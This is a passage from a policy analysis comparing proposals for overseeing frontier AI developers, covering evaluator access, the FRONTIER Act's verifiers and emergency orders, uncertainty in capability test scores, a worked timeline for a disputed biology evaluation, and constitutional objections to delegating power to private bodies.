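Evaluators can't do much if a company can withdraw access to its model whenever it dislikes their questions. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would put multiyear funding and access in the same agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one. The agreement would also cover models the company uses only internally.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. They would have to let the verifier see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

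Developers already grant some access voluntarily. Gadinis reports that METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month this spring testing unreleased models at four laboratories at once. Developers can evidently allow outside testing and still develop frontier models, though METR had no legal right to return if a laboratory refused.

### Findings that are too dangerous to publish

A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may reveal how to build one. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would divide findings into unclassified ratings, confidential reports for the developer, and classified details for the government. A small group with security clearances would use intelligence about real threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. Under the proposal, these arrangements should be in place before the first classified finding, because secrecy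 tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits.

They also fear that the evaluator could become a subsidiary of the intelligence agencies. Trump's choice of Jay Clayton to lead a task force on AI makes this fear more concrete (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). Clayton is the director of national intelligence and previously chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA. His experience in both roles is useful, but it is also a reason to write down where intelligence work ends and regulation begins.

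Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to contest a result. If the Commerce Department restricted a model under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to show the developer, at a hearing, all the information it relied on. That is fair to the developer but could discourage officials from using intelligence they can't share. Letting a few of the developer's lawyers and engineers obtain security clearances would reduce the problem.

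### Foreign and open-weight models

Thomas would bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering a closed foreign model unless the SRO had certified the version on sale in the United States. The supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those that passed. A business that deployed a registered model would attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas admits that individuals could still reach foreign models, but he expects the rules to cover most business use, which accounts for most of the volume.

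The open-weight registry would also prevent closed-model companies from using their seats on the SRO's board to keep open competitors out, because the supervisor would make the rules for open-weight models. The drawback is that open-weight companies would have no vote in the SRO.

Foreign companies would have no vote because, as Thomas points out, their staff could not get clearances for sensitive tests. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal, by contrast, would reserve seats for allied governments. The two positions are compatible if allied officials help write specifications but stay out of classified testing. In the long run, Thomas would like countries to test their own companies' models and recognise one another's approvals.

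A provisional certificate doesn't work for an open-weight model because the developer can't withdraw the model after release. Reviewers need to settle any serious doubt before release, even if this takes longer than for a closed model.

### How precise is a test result?

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that the science of frontier testing isn't settled and that results often carry unreported uncertainty. Suppose a biology test has 200 questions and a score of 60% triggers further duties. A model scores 63%. If the questions are a random sample of the relevant knowledge, the standard error is

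√(0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval then runs from about 56% to 70%, so the model's true level could be on either side of the threshold. Narrowing the margin of error to three points would take about 1,000 questions. Even then, the score would not show whether a skilled user could get more out of the model than the testers did.

The proposal would therefore certify a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring, rather than certify a model based on one test, and would label early results as provisional. Labeling them this way presents weak evidence honestly, but someone still has to decide whether a particular model can go on sale.

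### A disputed result 20 days before release

Suppose the developer submits this model 30 days before its planned release and receives the 63% score ten days later. The developer objects that the threshold falls within the score's margin of error, and that its safeguards block dangerous biology questions anyway.

None of the three designs contains a complete timetable, so the table assumes 7 days for a new test or a negotiation, 14 days for each formal review, and 3 days for an evaluator to refer the case to an agency. The 3-day figure comes from the FRONTIER Act's deadline for referring imminent dangers. Day 0 is the day of the result, and day 20 is the planned release.

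| Design | Days | Who decides | Step | Possible constitutional objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 0–7 | SRO staff | Repeat the test | A private body is compelling access |
| Thomas | 7–14 | SRO staff and the developer | Negotiate safeguards | No official reviews a settlement |
| Thomas | 14–28 | SRO adjudicator | Hold a hearing | The adjudicator lacks a federal appointment |
| Thomas | 28–42 | SRO board | Hear an appeal | Competitors are helping to judge the case |
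| Thomas | 42–56 | Supervising agency | Hear a further appeal | Official review comes after the lost launch |
| Cato | 0–3 | Private biology evaluator | Refer the case with a recommendation | Little, if it only recommends |
| Cato | 3–17 | Health department official | Get a second test, hear the developer and decide | Unfair procedure, if the evidence stays secret |
| Cato | 17 onwards | Federal court | Review a refusal | A restraint on speech, if releasing a model counts as speech |
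| Council on Foreign Relations | 0–7 | Original evaluator | Repeat the test with shared tools | Little, if the developer agreed to access |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 7–14 | Second evaluator | Check the result | Little, if the developer agreed to access |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 14 | Evaluators | Issue a rating | Publication could do lasting harm before official review |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 14–20 | Nobody named | Decide on release | None until a law gives someone the power |

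Thomas's appeals process would produce its first federal decision on day 56, which is 36 days after the planned launch. He says models would have to pass their safety evaluations before deployment, so a private body's finding would keep this model off the market until then. Shorter deadlines would not solve the problem, because even if every stage after the new test took only five days, the supervisor would not rule until day 27, a week after the planned launch.

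Thomas expects most disputes to end in settlement, and he may be right, but a developer facing a two-month appeal might accept conditions it thinks are wrong just to launch on time. It would be better for the supervisor to use its own enforcement powers. If the supervisor took over the case after the new test on day 7 and needed 14 days, it would decide on day 21, only a day late.

Frazier's design would produce a public decision on day 17. It is faster in this example because an official takes the case before a private hearing and appeal use up the time. Earlier supervision can therefore make a decision quicker and easier to defend in court. The advantage would disappear if the health department lacked staff, or if the same model also had a dispute at another agency.

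The Council on Foreign Relations design would provide better evidence by day 14, but the developer could still launch on day 20 whatever the evidence showed. The Council's second evaluation would be most useful as evidence for the official in Frazier's design to consider.

Frazier also leaves Congress to decide what happens if the official misses the deadline. If the model stayed blocked, a private finding alone would have stopped its release, which would invite a private nondelegation claim. If the developer could release it, an understaffed agency might allow the release of a dangerous model by missing the deadline. A temporary order from an official would briefly avoid both outcomes.

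### Orders that expire

Under the FRONTIER Act's version of such an order, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after a preliminary finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. Without a final order, the temporary order would end seven days after that ruling or at the 45-day limit, whichever came first.

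If the Secretary issued the order on day 5 of the example, it could last until day 50. A developer that requested a hearing the next day would get a ruling by day 36 and, if there were no final order, could release the model by day 43, which is still 23 days late. But the Secretary could restrict particular uses or users instead of the whole model, so the developer might launch on schedule on day 20 with the model's biology functions switched off.

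A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. The developer could challenge the order in the federal trial court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days.

The Act would probably not apply to the disputed biology score. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in specified kinds of incident. A score three points above a threshold, with a margin of error of nearly seven points, would not prove that such a risk was imminent. The Act does not require developers to pass a test before release, so the developer could probably launch.

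It also bars courts from reviewing a temporary order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary has issued a final order. If the Secretary let the temporary order expire instead, the developer might lose 45 days without a court ever ruling on its non-constitutional claims. The Secretary couldn't issue another temporary order on the same facts, but the developer might already have lost its launch.

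A separate 14-day hold would be better for borderline results. In the example, an official could impose it on day 3, when the evaluator refers the case, and lift it on day 17 unless a second test gave stronger evidence of danger. The developer would lose no launch time. Holding the model longer would require an emergency order under the stricter standard, which the developer could quickly challenge in court.

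### Who should hold each power?

In the Washington Examiner, Joseph Hoefer sums up his approach as "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". The division below applies that idea to each function.

| Function | Safest holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Private experts draft them and an agency adopts them | Developers know the technology, but a binding rule needs an official's approval |
| Testing | Private evaluators, with agency orders if a developer refuses access | Testing needs scarce skills, while compelling access is a public power |
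| Audit | Private auditors assigned by an agency | Developers can't choose the most lenient auditor |
| Certification | Private evaluators recommend it and an agency decides any refusal | A refusal can keep a model off the market |
| Fines | An agency, which sues if the developer contests the fine | A court can provide a jury where the Constitution requires one |
| Blocking a release | A properly appointed federal official, with prompt court review | The power is urgent and highly coercive |

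This division could work with Thomas's single organisation or with Frazier's network. For about a dozen frontier developers, two evaluators, each covering every major risk, would probably be enough. Each could check the other's disputed results, and Thomas's levy could fund both. A private body could still discipline its own staff and publish advice, but it would not fine developers or expel them from the market.

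### What each side would give up

Developers would have to open their models, including those they use only internally, and their safety records to outsiders. They would accept that a public official could veto a privately drafted standard or stop a release. They would also lose control over which developers the rules cover and who examines those developers.

In return, developers would get deadlines and protection from improvised restrictions like those of June 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, no federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through the Act's emergency procedure. A developer could sue an official who bypassed that procedure. The protection covers only restrictions based in substantial part on that risk, so an official could still impose export controls for a different reason, such as keeping technology from a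 foreign rival.

The government would rely on outside experts for most drafting and testing. It could reject their advice, but it should have to explain why. It would also accept that its orders expire if officials miss a deadline, even if they are still worried about the model. That is a serious risk if the agency is understaffed, so Congress would need to fund it before the deadlines took effect.

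Many public-interest groups would want more than this. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others demanded that the government set binding standards, require independent audits, and leave states free to go further. The division of powers above could meet the first two demands if the agency actually decided which standards to adopt.

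State law is the harder issue. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to be transparent about catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits or report incidents. Developers would value a single set of rules, but the coalition says Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. A possible compromise is for federal law to preempt a state duty only after the matching federal duty is in force and at least as strict.

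LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer have since published an outline for another bipartisan bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 19 November 2026).

### What would fail on the Washington Legal Foundation's view?

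Morgan doubts that a compromise between government and business would be the best policy, and says the Constitution might forbid it even if it were. His appointments objection covers examinations and rule-writing as well as enforcement. If the courts applied it to AI, they would strike down most of Thomas's design. The SRO would lose its power to examine developers, decide cases and impose penalties, even with the supervisor's approval.

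Frazier's private evaluators could still recommend standards and report test results. But if an evaluator imposed a suspension pending agency approval, a court might find that a private party was exercising executive power. It would be safer for the evaluator to send its evidence to an appointed official, who would make the initial decision. The Council on Foreign Relations specifications could still serve as advice, and would become binding only if an agency adopted them as its own rules.

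The most important uncertainty would be private testing, since all three designs depend on it. Federal law already requires public companies to have private accountants audit their books, and those accountants are not federal officers. An AI verifier in a similar role would have a good defence, especially if it could not punish anyone. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers have a broader right to see records at any time, which looks more like a government examination. However, the Attorney General would have to go to court to penalise a developer that refused, which helps the Act's defence.

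The Act also lets state attorneys general sue for federal penalties, and a strict reading of Morgan's argument could threaten that power too, although other federal laws contain similar provisions. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders would be much safer from constitutional challenge, because the President appoints the Secretary with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the Secretary at will. For the same reason, the decision to block a model would have little protection from White House pressure.
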